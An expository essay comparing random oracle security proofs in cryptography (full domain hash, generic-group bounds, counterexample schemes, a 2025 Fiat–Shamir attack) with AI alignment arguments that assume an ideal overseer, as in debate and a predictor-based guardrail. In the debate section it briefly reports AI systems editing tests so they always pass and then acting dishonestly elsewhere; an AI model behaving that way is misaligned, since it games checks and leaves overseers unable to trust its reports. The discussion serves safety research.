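# What proofs with an ideal component rule out, and where they leave the risk

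## Ideal components in security proofs and alignment arguments

A security proof in cryptography is a mathematical argument that no attacker with limited resources can break a given system, as long as some stated problem is hard to solve. In many of these proofs, cryptographers replace one part of the system, most often the hash function, with a perfect stand-in and prove the altered system secure. The stand-in is called the ideal component, and the part that engineers use in its place is the real component. Cryptographers have disagreed since the 1990s about how much can be learned from such a proof about the system with the real component. The same question now arises in AI safety, where researchers write similar proofs with an ideal human judge or an ideal forecaster as the ideal component.

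### Hash functions, attackers and reductions

A hash function compresses an input of any length to a string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, turns a single word or a feature film into 256 bits. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share an output. Cryptographers call such pairs collisions, and designers try to make them infeasible to find. Block (2026) observes in a graduate lecture that almost every practical cryptographic system relies on a hash function somewhere. In practice, people expect much more than collision resistance. For the hash function MD5 on short inputs, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) wrote in *Random Oracles are Practical* that it should be hard to find an input that hashes to itself, for example, or one whose 128-bit output contains more than 120 ones. They knew of no formal definition that captured most of what people wanted from a hash function.

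The attacker in a security proof is an algorithm, and the definition of security fixes what it receives, how long it may run and what counts as success. In a digital signature scheme, for example, the owner holds a secret key, which produces signatures, and publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can check them. An attacker on the scheme, called a forger, starts with the public key and can obtain the owner's signatures on any messages it chooses. It succeeds if it then produces a valid signature on a message the owner never signed, even if that message is gibberish. The limits on the forger are also generous. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, thought it reasonable to allow for 2^30 (about a billion) signed messages and 2^60 computations of the hash function.

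Cryptographers use a reduction to show that no such forger exists. They suppose that one does, and use it as a subroutine in an algorithm that solves a problem they believe to be hard. If the problem really is hard, the forger cannot exist.

The hard problem used below is inverting the RSA function. The key's owner multiplies two large secret primes to get N, and picks exponents e and d so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder on division by N, gives back the original number. Anyone who knows N and e can compute the RSA function, f(x) = x^e mod N. For large enough N, finding x from a random value of f(x) appears infeasible without d or the two primes.

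Damgård argues in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* that a reduction moves the doubt onto the hard problem rather than removing it. The reduction may also be loose. An attack that takes time T might yield only a solver that takes time T^2, and designers then need larger keys for the proof to give a useful guarantee. But even a loose reduction rules out attacks that avoid solving the hard problem. Damgård's example is an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption, which Daniel Bleichenbacher broke with carefully chosen ciphertexts and without inverting the RSA function. Any reduction to the RSA problem would have excluded that attack. Damgård adds that a reduction holds only within a model of what the attacker can see. If the model leaves out the radiation that a decryption device gives off, the proof does not cover an attacker who measures it.

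### The random oracle

For many efficient schemes, nobody could find a reduction that relied only on a specific property of the hash function, such as collision resistance. Bellare and Rogaway responded in 1993 by letting the proof assume a random oracle, a public, truly random function that every party, including the attacker, can use only by asking for its values.

One can picture a clerk with an empty notebook. When someone sends in a string that is not in the notebook, the clerk tosses coins to produce an output, records the string and the output, and returns the output. If the string is already there, the clerk returns the recorded output. Everyone who asks about the same string therefore gets the same value, and nobody knows anything about that value until someone asks.

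Bellare and Rogaway proposed a four-step method. The designer defines the security goal in a world where all parties share a random oracle, devises a protocol for that world, proves that the protocol meets the goal, and finally instantiates the oracle by replacing every call to it with a computation of some concrete hash function. Bellare and Rogaway described instantiation as a heuristic step, which people trust to work because of experience, but held that much of the assurance remains after it.

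No real hash function is a random oracle, because a real one has a short public description. A random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs has no description shorter than a table with 2^256 rows, which no conceivable storage could hold. The specification of SHA-256, by contrast, fits in a few pages. Anyone who has it can compute any value without querying an oracle, and can also study how the function produces its outputs.

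Ribeiro's lecture notes, *The Random Oracle Model*, contain a short example. Two people share a secret key k of n bits. To show that a message m comes from one of them, the sender attaches a tag, H(k‖m), the hash of the key followed by the message. Suppose H is a random oracle with ℓ-bit outputs. An attacker who wants a tag for a new message can guess the tag, which works with probability 2^-ℓ, or try out keys by querying the oracle. With q queries, the attacker finds the right key with probability at most q/2^n. The chance of a forgery is therefore at most 2^-ℓ + q/2^n, which is tiny for sensible key and tag lengths.

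The scheme is secure with the ideal component but breaks when H is a hash function that follows the Merkle–Damgård design, as many standard ones do. Such a function processes its input block by block, and its output is in effect its internal state after the last block. An attacker who sees the tag for m can continue from that state, add another block, and get a correct tag for a longer message without learning k. The block-by-block structure is a defect here, meaning a property of the real component that the ideal one lacks and an attacker can use.

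### Full domain hash

One signature scheme, full domain hash, illustrates most of the argument about random oracles. Bellare and Rogaway described it in 1993 and named it in 1996. With RSA, the scheme works as follows.

1. The owner generates N, e and d, publishes N and e, and keeps d secret.
2. To sign a message M, the owner computes y = H(M), a number below N, and then the signature x = y^d mod N.
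3. To check a signature x on M, anyone computes x^e mod N and accepts if the result equals H(M).

With toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a message that hashes to 31 gets the signature 4. The verifier computes 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and accepts the signature because this matches the hash.

Without the hash function in this scheme, a forger could pick any x, compute x^e mod N, and present the result as a message with x as its signature. Because the scheme uses a hash, the forger would also need a message that hashes to that number.

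A "full domain" hash spreads its values over the whole domain of the RSA function. Widely used standards of the 1990s instead hashed a message to 128 bits and padded the result with fixed bytes to the length of N, so at most 2^128 values could appear, out of roughly 2^1024 for the key sizes of the time. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no attack on this scheme, but they objected that the padded values form a sparse and very structured set, so the hardness of inverting RSA at a random point could not justify the scheme even if the hash function were ideal. For full domain hash, they had a reduction that turns a successful forger into an algorithm for inverting RSA, provided that H is a random oracle.

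### Generic attacks and residual risk

A generic attack uses a component only through its inputs and outputs, so it would also work on the ideal component. For example, some attacks on full domain hash would collect many hash values and search them for useful coincidences, without using any details of how the function computes them. The tag forgery in Ribeiro's example is not generic, because it depends on what the hash function does between blocks.

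*The Random Oracle Model – What Does It Mean?*, a web note from the University of Waterloo, recommends reading every random oracle proof as assuming that the attacker treats the hash function as random, and as assuming nothing about the hash function itself. This seems clearly better than assuming that the hash function is random, which is never true. Some attackers do treat it as random, though others don't.

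The note supports the reading with a comparison from another part of cryptography. In a group, a set of elements with a multiplication-like operation, the discrete logarithm problem is to recover the exponent x from an element g and its power g^x. Victor Shoup proved that a generic algorithm, one that handles group elements only as opaque labels, needs about √n steps in a group of n elements, where n is prime. For the whole numbers modulo a prime, index calculus is faster because it uses the fact that the elements are numbers. For suitable elliptic curves, the note reports that all known algorithms are generic. Shoup's theorem applies equally to both families of groups, but people have found extra structure to exploit only in the first.

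The residual risk is the set of failures that a proof does not exclude. For full domain hash, these include an efficient way to invert RSA and anything outside the model, such as a thief copying d from the owner's computer. The remaining risk comes from the hash function alone only when both are set aside, and even then there is disagreement about whether it must come from a specific defect.

### Overseers, debate and predictors

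Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. A program can score a system's output during training for some tasks, such as by checking a numerical answer, but for many others the score has to come from an overseer, a person or system whose judgements are used to train or check an AI. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many approaches to training safe AI depend on humans or weaker AI systems supervising more capable ones.

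The overseer may not be able to tell good work from bad. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent carrying out a social science research project. It could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups, choose the most surprising one and write the paper around it, and even an expert might not notice. Poor supervision also has consequences beyond the task. They point out that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

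Debate is one proposal for helping the overseer, here called the judge. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge considers only the line of argument that the debaters think decisive, rather than every consideration. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to test whether that holds for real judges and real questions.

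To prove anything about debate, early theory had to replace the judge with something precisely defined. It used an algorithm H, which takes a statement and returns true or false, and showed that with the right H and perfect play, debate can settle much harder questions than H could alone. Later theory treats human judgement as a black box that any party can query in a single step. This is the human oracle, also written H, and according to Li and colleagues all earlier theoretical work on debate models the judge this way. Unlike a random oracle, it need not give random answers. In the basic version, it is ideal because each question has one fixed answer, whoever asks and however many similar questions came before. Instantiation here means replacing H with a person, or more often with an AI model that imitates people's verdicts, since human time is expensive.

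The other alignment case concerns a predictor, a system whose forecasts people or other systems rely on. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to train one that assigns probabilities to statements about the world and to use it as a guardrail. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much a proposed answer or action would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with doing nothing, and blocks it if the increase exceeds a set threshold. The ideal component is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow exactly, by the rules of probability, from a starting set of beliefs and all the training data. The real component is a neural network that approximates those probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue for safety relative to the posterior and acknowledge that the posterior itself could miss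 a hazard on which there is little data.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses the hope that debate protocols will do for AI training what cryptographic protocols do for the design of secure computer systems, and that provable guarantees will "provide clear limits on the ways in which things can go wrong".

The cryptographic claim examined here is that if a scheme is secure with a random oracle, any attack on the version with a real hash function must exploit a specific defect of that function. The alignment claim is that if a training protocol or safety argument is sound with an ideal overseer or predictor, any failure in practice must come from a difference between the real overseer or predictor and the ideal one.

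Either claim could be true but of little use, so we also have to ask when knowing that a failure must lie in the real component helps anyone find it or estimate how likely it is. A hash function has a public specification a few pages long, and cryptanalysts have decades of practice at looking for flaws in such functions. A human judge has no specification, and the ways people depart from an ideal judge might include nearly everything anyone was worried about to begin with.

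## The view that any attack must exploit the real component

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi reported a widespread belief that any attack on a scheme with a random oracle proof must exploit a specific flaw in the hash function. They then built schemes for which this belief is false. But those schemes are artificial, and there is a good case for the view, based on how the proofs work and on experience with schemes that have them.

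### Bellare and Rogaway's thesis

Bellare and Rogaway had no proof for instantiation, the heuristic last step of their 1993 method, but they held that a well-chosen hash function should work in any protocol not deliberately designed to defeat the method. The only things an engineer would need to know about the protocol to choose the hash function are how many oracles it uses and how long their inputs and outputs are.

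The exception for sabotage is needed because a scheme can be designed to fail with one particular hash function. For example, a signature scheme could have the owner publish the secret key if the hash of the word "zero" equals the value that SHA-256 gives for that word. This always happens with SHA-256, but with a random oracle it has probability 2^-256. Bellare and Rogaway knew that such examples were easy to make, so they required the protocol, and the problem it solves, to be independent of the hash function, but they did not define independence. One of their sample constructions offers a practical safeguard. The engineer draws a random 512-bit constant at instantiation and mixes it into every input, so nobody could have designed the protocol around the resulting function.

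For the hash function, they rejected plain MD5 because its block-by-block structure makes the tag scheme H(k‖m) insecure. They also rejected MD5's compression function, which processes each block, because researchers had found collisions in it. They thought better candidates were the first 64 bits of MD5's output, or MD5 applied to the input written twice.

The attack on the tag scheme fits their thesis well, since it exploits a property they had warned about. Coron, Dodis and colleagues (2005) showed in *A new Design Criteria for Hash-Functions* that engineers can remove this property by changing the function, for example by dropping part of its output, without changing the scheme.

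### The proof for full domain hash

In full domain hash, a signature on a message M is a number x for which x^e mod N = H(M). Bellare and Rogaway published an exact version of the scheme's security proof in 1996. They assume a forger exists and turn it into an inverter, an algorithm that receives N, e and a random number y and tries to find the x for which x^e mod N = y.

The inverter runs the forger as a subroutine, so it must supply what the forger would get in a real attack: a public key, hash values, and signatures on messages of the forger's choice. It does not have the secret exponent d, so it cannot sign in the normal way. But it also simulates the random oracle, so it can pick a signature first and set the hash value to match.

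1. The inverter gives the forger N and e as the public key. It also picks a random position j between 1 and q, where q is the number of different messages that will come up.
2. When the forger asks for the hash of the i-th message, and i is not j, the inverter picks a random number r_i, computes r_i^e mod N, and returns the result as the hash value.
3. When the forger asks for the hash of the j-th message, the inverter returns its own challenge, y.
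4. When the forger asks for a signature on the i-th message, the inverter returns r_i. This is valid, because r_i^e mod N is the hash value it gave out for that message. If the forger asks for a signature on the j-th message, the inverter has none to give and stops.
5. When the forger finally outputs a forged signature x, the inverter outputs x too. If the forgery is valid and is on the j-th message, then x^e mod N = y, and the inverter has solved its problem.

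The RSA function only shuffles the numbers it works on, so if r_i is random, then r_i^e mod N is random too. Since y is also random, the forger receives answers with the same distribution as those of a true random oracle, and it succeeds with its usual probability, ε. It gets no information about j, so a successful forgery is on the j-th message one time in q. The stop in step 4 does not interfere in those cases, because a forgery only counts if the owner never signed the message. The inverter therefore succeeds with probability at least ε/q.

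If the forger requests or forges a signature without first asking for the hash, the inverter makes the hash query itself, so q is at most the number of hash queries plus the number of signing queries plus one. The Bellare and Rogaway proof of 1993 handled this slightly differently. With n hash queries and k-bit hash values, their inverter succeeded with probability at least (ε − 2^-k)/n. The 2^-k term allows for a forger that guesses a signature for a message it has never hashed.

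A small example shows how the inverter places its challenge among the hash values. Let N = 33 and e = 3, and let the challenge be to find the cube root of 26 modulo 33. The inverter allows for four messages and picks j = 3. For the first, second and fourth messages it picks 2, 7 and 8, cubes them, and returns the remainders modulo 33, which are 8, 13 and 17, as hash values. For the third it returns 26. If the forger asks for a signature on the second message, the inverter returns 7, which is valid because 7^3 = 343 leaves a remainder of 13. If the forger then forges a signature on the third message, that signature must be 5, the only valid one, since 5^3 = 125 leaves a remainder of 26. The inverter then has its cube root. If the forger had chosen the first message instead, the inverter would only have got back the 2 it picked and would not have found the cube root of 26.

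At realistic sizes, the factor q weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose a forger obtains all 2^60 hash values and 2^30 signatures it is allowed, and succeeds half the time. The inverter then succeeds with probability only about 2^-61. The proof therefore rules out this forger only if nobody can invert RSA with even that probability in the time the forger takes plus one RSA computation per hash value. To limit the chance of forgery to about 2^-40, one must assume that the chance of inversion is at most 2^-100, which requires a larger N and makes signing slower.

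Bellare and Rogaway designed a second scheme, PSS, to avoid this loss. The signer adds a fresh random seed to each message before hashing it. The inverter can then work its challenge into the answer to every relevant hash query, multiplied by a different known factor each time. It can still sign on request by picking a seed that the forger has not used. Whichever message the forger chooses, the inverter can divide out the factor and solve its challenge. By their estimate, full domain hash needed a 3447-bit N to match the guarantee that PSS gave with 1024 bits. They did not think full domain hash was a bad scheme, and they had no attack that exploited the difference. But two random oracle proofs that rule out the same kind of attack can give guarantees of very different strength.

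### What the proof implies about real attacks

The inverter must see the forger's hash queries and choose the answers itself. It can do neither if the forger runs SHA-256 on its own computer. The proof therefore gives no way to turn an attack on the real scheme into an RSA inverter, and any conclusion about real attacks requires a less direct argument.

If nobody can invert RSA within a certain time with probability above ε′, then a forger that takes somewhat less time and uses at most q messages has a probability of at most δ = qε′ of breaking the scheme with a random oracle. This probability is an average over all possible oracle functions, keys and coin tosses. Any forger with an average above δ would therefore give an inverter that succeeds with probability above ε′.

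Suppose an attack succeeds at least half the time against the scheme with a particular hash function h. The same attack can be run with randomly chosen functions in place of h. If the attack has the code of h built in, it still runs, but its calculations use the wrong function. If RSA is as hard as assumed, the attack's average success rate over all functions is at most δ, so it can succeed at least half the time for at most a fraction 2δ of them. With δ = 2^-40, that is about one function in 550 billion. So h is one of these rare functions, and the attack depends on something about h that almost all functions lack.

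This much is a theorem, given the assumption about RSA. But it doesn't establish what the "something" is. It could be just a short description, which every usable hash function has and almost all functions lack. The belief that Canetti and colleagues reported goes further, holding that the attack must use a specific flaw in h, which suggests that a better function would have avoided it. For natural schemes this is a conjecture, supported by experience.

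In the Waterloo note *The Random Oracle Model*, the cryptographer Douglas Stinson reads the proof as assuming something about the attacker and nothing about the hash function. This reading needs only the weaker claim. Stinson calls the attacks that the proof excludes "hash-generic". He accepts that other attacks might exploit how the function computes its values, and that they might work for some hash functions or even all of them. His reading is therefore compatible with the counterexamples of Canetti and colleagues, but it gives no reason to think that non-generic attacks are rare.

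The view does help a cryptanalyst decide where to look. Multiplying two RSA signatures gives a valid signature for the product of their hash values. In the toy example, the first two messages have hash values 8 and 13 and signatures 2 and 7. The product of the hash values is 104, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the modulus, 33. The product of the signatures is 14, which is the signature of any message that hashes to 5, because 14 cubed also leaves a remainder of 5. A forger who could find three messages related in this way could have two of them signed and then forge the third. If RSA is hard, the proof excludes every generic way of doing this at realistic sizes, including ways nobody has thought of. Against a real hash function, the forger would need a shortcut for finding such messages, and a cryptanalyst can search for one.

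A known defect may, however, be irrelevant to a given scheme. *Salvaging Merkle-Damgård for Practical Applications* (Dodis, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2009) points out that the extension attack that breaks the tag scheme does not help an attacker against full domain hash, because the attacker already knows every message that the signer hashes.

### The parallel with generic groups

Stinson borrowed the word "generic" from work on discrete logarithms, where cryptographers have had a clearer idea of which attacks are generic and which are not. In *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, Shoup (1997) proved the square-root bound in a model where an algorithm is given random labels for g and g^x and has to find x. It can give an oracle two labels and get back the label of the product or quotient of the two elements. It learns nothing from a label except whether it has seen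 that label before.

The proof of Shoup's bound is short. In a group of prime order p, every group element the algorithm can compute has the form g^(ax+b), for known coefficients a and b. Two different expressions ax + b and a′x + b′ agree modulo p for at most one value of x. After m operations there are roughly m²/2 pairs of expressions, so for a random x the chance that any pair agrees is at most about m²/(2p). If no pair agrees, the algorithm has received only unrelated random labels and can do little better than guess x.

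A typical 256-bit elliptic curve has a group of about 2^256 elements. A generic algorithm needs about 2^128 operations in this group for a good chance of success, and with 2^100 operations it succeeds with a probability of roughly 2^-57. Nobody can improve on this bound by much, because generic algorithms that reach it exist. Teske (2001), in *Square-Root Algorithms for the Discrete Logarithm Problem (A Survey)*, lists two, the rho method and the baby-step giant-step method. To find x from g^x in a group of 10,000 elements, the baby-step giant-step method stores the first 100 powers of g in a table, then divides g^x by g^100 repeatedly until the result appears in the table. This takes at most about 100 divisions, and the position in the table together with the number of divisions gives x.

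Index calculus is an attack of the other kind. For example, an attacker working with the numbers from 1 to 100 under multiplication modulo 101, with g = 2, might want to find the x for which 2^x leaves a remainder of 42.

- Since 2^7 = 128 leaves 27, which is 3^3, three times the logarithm of 3 must equal 7. Exponents here repeat after 100, so the logarithm of 3 is 69, because 3 × 69 = 207.
- Since 2^9 = 512 leaves 7, the logarithm of 7 is 9.
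- Since 42 = 2 × 3 × 7, its logarithm is 1 + 69 + 9 = 79.

The method relies on 27 being a power of 3 and 42 having small factors, which an algorithm given only random labels in place of these numbers could not detect. For large primes, the attacker collects many relations between small primes and solves them together, and the total work grows far more slowly than the square root of the group's size. For elliptic curves, Shoup concluded that an algorithm much faster than the known generic ones would have to exploit the particular way the curve represents its elements.

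In *The Structured Generic-Group Model*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu similarly write that the bound means "any fast algorithm must be non-generic". It leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists. They also calculated how much structure an attack would need. In their model, the algorithm is given some products of group elements, such as the products of small whole numbers, without using the oracle, which it must use for all others. If the given products involve only a fraction δ of the elements, then in a group of prime order q the algorithm still needs about √q or 1/δ operations, whichever is smaller. An attack that took 2^80 operations on a group of about 2^256 elements would therefore have to exploit structure in at least about one element in 2^80. They showed that a basic form of index calculus is close to optimal for the structure it uses, but they did not try to model the most advanced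 versions.

This narrows down the possible attacks more usefully than saying only that an attack must be non-generic, because a mathematician who finds structure in a group can estimate whether there is enough of it to matter. The estimate holds only for the kind of structure the model describes.

Recent news about encryption shows how little protection the generic bound gives by itself. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, a British official confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery but declined to name the algorithms or say whether quantum computers were involved (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The cryptographer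 Filippo Valsorda read the guidance accompanying the US announcement as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*).

Shoup's theorem would remain true even if someone found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms on these curves. The attack would either exploit how the curves represent their points or run on a quantum computer, which falls outside Shoup's model because it can apply the group operation to many elements in superposition. Anyone who had taken 2^128 as the strength of the curve would have been mistaken, because that figure is only a bound on generic attacks by ordinary computers.

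### The case from experience

When Bellare and Rogaway wrote in 1993, designers usually proposed a protocol, looked for attacks, and patched the protocol when they found one. Bellare and Rogaway thought this had worked badly. A proof with a random oracle does not show how well the real hash function replaces the oracle, but they considered such a proof a great improvement on trusting a protocol merely because nobody had broken it yet. In 2009, after thousands of such proofs, Dodis and colleagues still counted a random oracle proof as evidence that a scheme is "structurally sound", while accepting that it does not always guarantee security.

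Shai Halevi defended the method in the same paper that contains the counterexamples. Halevi, Canetti and their coauthor disagreed about what their results meant, so each wrote a separate conclusion. Halevi wanted theory to explain why schemes with random oracle proofs had held up so well, and considered three possible explanations. Halevi dismissed one of them, luck.

Another explanation was that some of the schemes are insecure and nobody has found the attacks yet. Halevi found this somewhat more attractive. A proof rules out attacks that would also work with a random oracle, and these are often easier to find, so any remaining attack could take longer to find. Halevi added that this explanation becomes less likely with each year that passes without an attack. That seems right, but the lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because the proof has already ruled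 out the attacks that people would have found first.

The last explanation was that the published schemes share some feature, not yet identified, that makes security with a random oracle carry over to a real hash function. Halevi expected this feature to be hard to find, because the paper's techniques can slightly alter almost any scheme so that it keeps its proof but is insecure with any real hash function. The feature would have to be present in the original scheme and absent from the altered one.

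Halevi's practical advice did not depend on which explanation is correct. Halevi called the method a very useful engineering tool and much preferred standards built on schemes with random oracle proofs to those built on schemes without them. But Halevi thought such a proof was never enough on its own, because it rules out a broad class of attacks without implying that others cannot be found.

Stinson's note, *The Random Oracle Model*, makes the stronger claim that nobody had broken a practical protocol that had a random oracle proof and used a good hash function, such as SHA-1. The praise for SHA-1 suggests that Stinson wrote this in the early 2000s. The claim now needs qualifying because of a 2025 attack on a proof system built with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces a verifier's random questions with hash values.

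In a 2015 retrospective, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes defended the random oracle model, arguing that there was no evidence that a scheme has a real-world weakness just because its proof needs a random oracle. They also gave several examples in which designers changed a protocol to avoid random oracles and introduced new weaknesses. This is a good reason to keep using such proofs, and it would remain one even if some attacks on the real schemes did not depend on a specific flaw in the hash function.

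## The view that the proof does not support this conclusion

Some attacks on schemes with random oracle proofs succeed whichever hash function the engineer chooses. Canetti and colleagues described attacks of this kind in 1998, on signature and encryption schemes they had designed to fail. In 2025, three researchers described one on a type of proof system already in use on blockchains. A cryptanalyst looking for a specific flaw in the hash function would have missed these attacks.

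### A party that reveals its secret

The simplest example in the 1998 paper resembles the signature scheme rigged to fail with SHA-256. An honest party sends each message m it receives to the oracle and reveals a secret if the answer equals f(m), where f is one fixed hash function. With a random oracle and 256-bit outputs, each message matches with probability 2^-256, so an attacker who tries 2^60 messages succeeds with probability 2^-196. Once an engineer replaces the oracle with f, every message matches, and the attacker gets the secret on the first attempt.

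Bellare and Rogaway's independence condition excludes this example, because the protocol has f written into it. Choosing the function at random also rules out the example, so Canetti and colleagues considered a family of functions f_s, one for each k-bit seed s. Someone picks s at random during setup and publishes it, and everyone then uses f_s. The designer writes the protocol before s is picked, so the protocol cannot compare the oracle's answer with the value of f_s. Bellare and Rogaway's random constant works in the same way. One could still hope that some well-designed family would be safe in every protocol.

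### Evasive relations

To show that no family is a good replacement for a random oracle, Canetti and colleagues looked for a property that any such replacement would need. They chose the infeasibility of finding an input that stands in some rare relation to its output. They called a relation evasive if nobody who queries a random oracle can feasibly find an input that stands in that relation to the oracle's answer. For long outputs, "the output consists only of zeros" is evasive, but "the output begins with a zero" is not, since about half of all inputs satisfy it. A family is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation, even someone who knows the seed cannot feasibly find an input that satisfies the relation.

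The proof that no family has this property takes only a few lines. Given a family, consider the relation that pairs each seed s with f_s(s), the output of the seed's own function on s. Each input has at most one output that satisfies this relation, so a query to a random oracle with ℓ-bit outputs satisfies it with probability at most 2^-ℓ. The relation is therefore evasive. But an attacker who knows the seed of the installed function can use that seed as the input, and the input and output will always satisfy the relation.

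For example, with the toy family f_s(x) = sx + 1 modulo 11, the relation pairs 3 with 10 and 4 with 6. If the set-up selects s = 4, the attacker enters 4, and the function returns 6, the remainder when 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 is divided by 11. A random function with values from 0 to 10 would return 6 on that input only one time in 11.

This argument requires inputs at least as long as the seed. Canetti and colleagues extended it to families whose seeds are shorter than an input and an output combined, but left open whether families with longer seeds could be correlation intractable.

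### Signature schemes that fail with every family

They then used the evasive relation to build a broken signature scheme. They started with a secure scheme and added a step in which the signer first checks whether the message and its hash value satisfy the relation for some family F. If so, the signer outputs the secret key. Otherwise, it signs as usual. With a random oracle, a forger cannot find a message that triggers the extra step, so the new scheme is as secure as the old one. If an engineer replaces the oracle with a function from F, its seed is public, so a forger can ask for a signature on the seed and receive the secret key.

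This produces a bad scheme for every hash family, but an engineer could avoid the problem by using that scheme with a different family. To prevent this, Canetti and colleagues numbered all the algorithms that might compute a hash family. The signer now reads each message as a number i and a seed s, and checks whether the oracle's answer on that message equals the i-th family's output with seed s. Whichever family the engineer chooses has some number i, so the forger asks for a signature on that i and s.

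The remaining difficulty was speed, because the signer might have to run any algorithm on the list, and no single polynomial bounds the running times of all efficient algorithms. Canetti and colleagues allowed n^(log n) steps for an input of n bits. When n is 1,024, that is 2^100 steps, which is too slow for a practical signature scheme.

They solved this by moving the long computation from the signer to the forger, using a type of short proof that Silvio Micali had devised. Such a proof shows that a computation gives a stated result, and checking it is far faster than running a long computation. The forger's message now also contains a proof that the comparison would succeed, and the signer checks only the proof. The time needed to write the proof depends on how long the computation actually takes, not on the upper limit of n^(log n), so the forger can write it quickly for any practical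 hash family. With a random oracle, the forger cannot feasibly find a message for which the comparison succeeds, or a convincing proof of a false statement. The resulting signature scheme is efficient and has a security proof in the random oracle model, but it is insecure with every hash family.

The argument does not depend on whether Micali's proofs, which themselves rely on a random oracle, are safe with a real hash function. Nobody knew whether they were, but the forger only has to prove a true statement, and proofs of true statements pass the check with any function.

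The final scheme names no particular hash function, and its designer can publish it before anyone picks a family or a seed. Bellare and Rogaway's random constant gives no protection, because the forger can copy it into the message. They could reply that a scheme which compares its oracle with every possible program is not independent of the hash function, but it is hard to see how a definition of independence could exclude this scheme without also excluding useful systems that check proofs about arbitrary programs. Their exception for protocols deliberately designed to defeat the method is a better reply, and it clearly covers this scheme. The counterexample therefore refutes the general belief about attacks but leaves the question open for natural schemes.

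### What Canetti and Goldreich concluded

Canetti and colleagues called their schemes unnatural and made no claim about any published scheme, though the same alteration works on almost any cryptographic application. Canetti and Goldreich still drew harsher conclusions than Halevi.

Canetti accepted that cryptographers must leave details out of their models. For example, they usually treat networked computers as simple machines that pass messages to each other, and ignore the operating system. Canetti considered this a sound abstraction because a protocol that is secure in the simple model has some secure implementation, even if it is hard to build. He called the random oracle method a bad abstraction because a scheme that is secure with a random oracle may have no secure implementation. He also objected that the method breaks the link between a scheme's security and the well-studied hard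 problem behind its proof. An attack on full domain hash with a real hash function, for example, need not solve the RSA problem.

Goldreich considered the inference from a proof with a random oracle to the security of a real scheme invalid even before the new counterexamples, because nobody had ever justified it. He accepted such a proof as a sanity check. In his view, designers should discard a scheme that fails the check, but should not treat a pass as evidence that an implementation is secure. He even suggested that researchers leave random oracle proofs out of their papers for the time being, because readers were likely to misunderstand them.

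Goldreich is right that the deduction is invalid, but I think he is wrong to deny that a pass is evidence at all. Judging this takes only simple arithmetic.

Suppose that 50 of 100 proposed schemes are insecure, and that the check catches 40 of those 50 and passes all the secure ones. Then 50 of the 60 schemes that pass are secure, compared with half of the original 100. But passing the check is weak evidence of security if whoever chose the scheme, or part of it, wanted it to pass and then fail in use.

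### The Fiat–Shamir transform

The 2025 attack concerns systems that let one computer prove to another that a statement is true. In a typical exchange, the prover first commits to some values by sending a short string that fixes them. The verifier then sends a random challenge, and the prover answers it. If the statement is false, the prover can answer only a tiny fraction of the possible challenges, and it must commit before learning which one it will get.

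This back-and-forth is inconvenient when thousands of computers on a blockchain must check the same proof. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover compute the challenge by hashing the statement and the commitment. Anyone can later repeat the calculation. A prover who dislikes the challenge can change the commitment, but this also changes the challenge. If one challenge in 2^100 would let a false statement through, a prover who tries 2^60 commitments has only about a 2^-40 chance of succeeding.

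David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat–Shamir transform is secure with a random oracle. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Goldwasser and Kalai constructed secure identification schemes that the transform turns into insecure signature schemes, whatever the hash function. These schemes were contrived. A 2023 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare stated that no natural scheme with a random oracle proof had yet turned out to be insecure in the real world.

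### Proving a false statement

That changed when *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presented an attack on a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. GKR lets a prover show that a program gives a certain output, while the verifier does much less work than it would take to run the program. The program is written as a circuit, with layers of additions and multiplications. In the version attacked, the circuit also takes a witness, an input that the prover supplies and the verifier does not see. The prover claims that some witness makes the circuit produce a given output.

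1. The verifier starts with a digest of the circuit, which is a short string that identifies it. The prover sends the claimed output and a commitment to the witness.
2. The verifier picks a random number r. Both parties treat the output as a polynomial, and the prover's claim becomes a claim about the value of that polynomial at r.
3. The prover and verifier reduce this to a claim about the layer below, and continue down to the inputs, where the verifier can check the claim against the commitment.

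When the output is two numbers, the polynomial is a straight line that equals the first number at 0 and the second at 1. Suppose a circuit really outputs 37 and 36, but the prover claims that it outputs 0 and 0. The true line is 37 − X, and the claimed line is 0 everywhere, so they agree only at X = 37. If the verifier chooses r from 2^128 possible numbers, the chance that r is 37 is 2^-128. With any other r, the prover must defend a false claim about the polynomial's value, which the later steps will almost certainly expose. If r is 37, that claim is true, and the prover can complete the remaining steps honestly.

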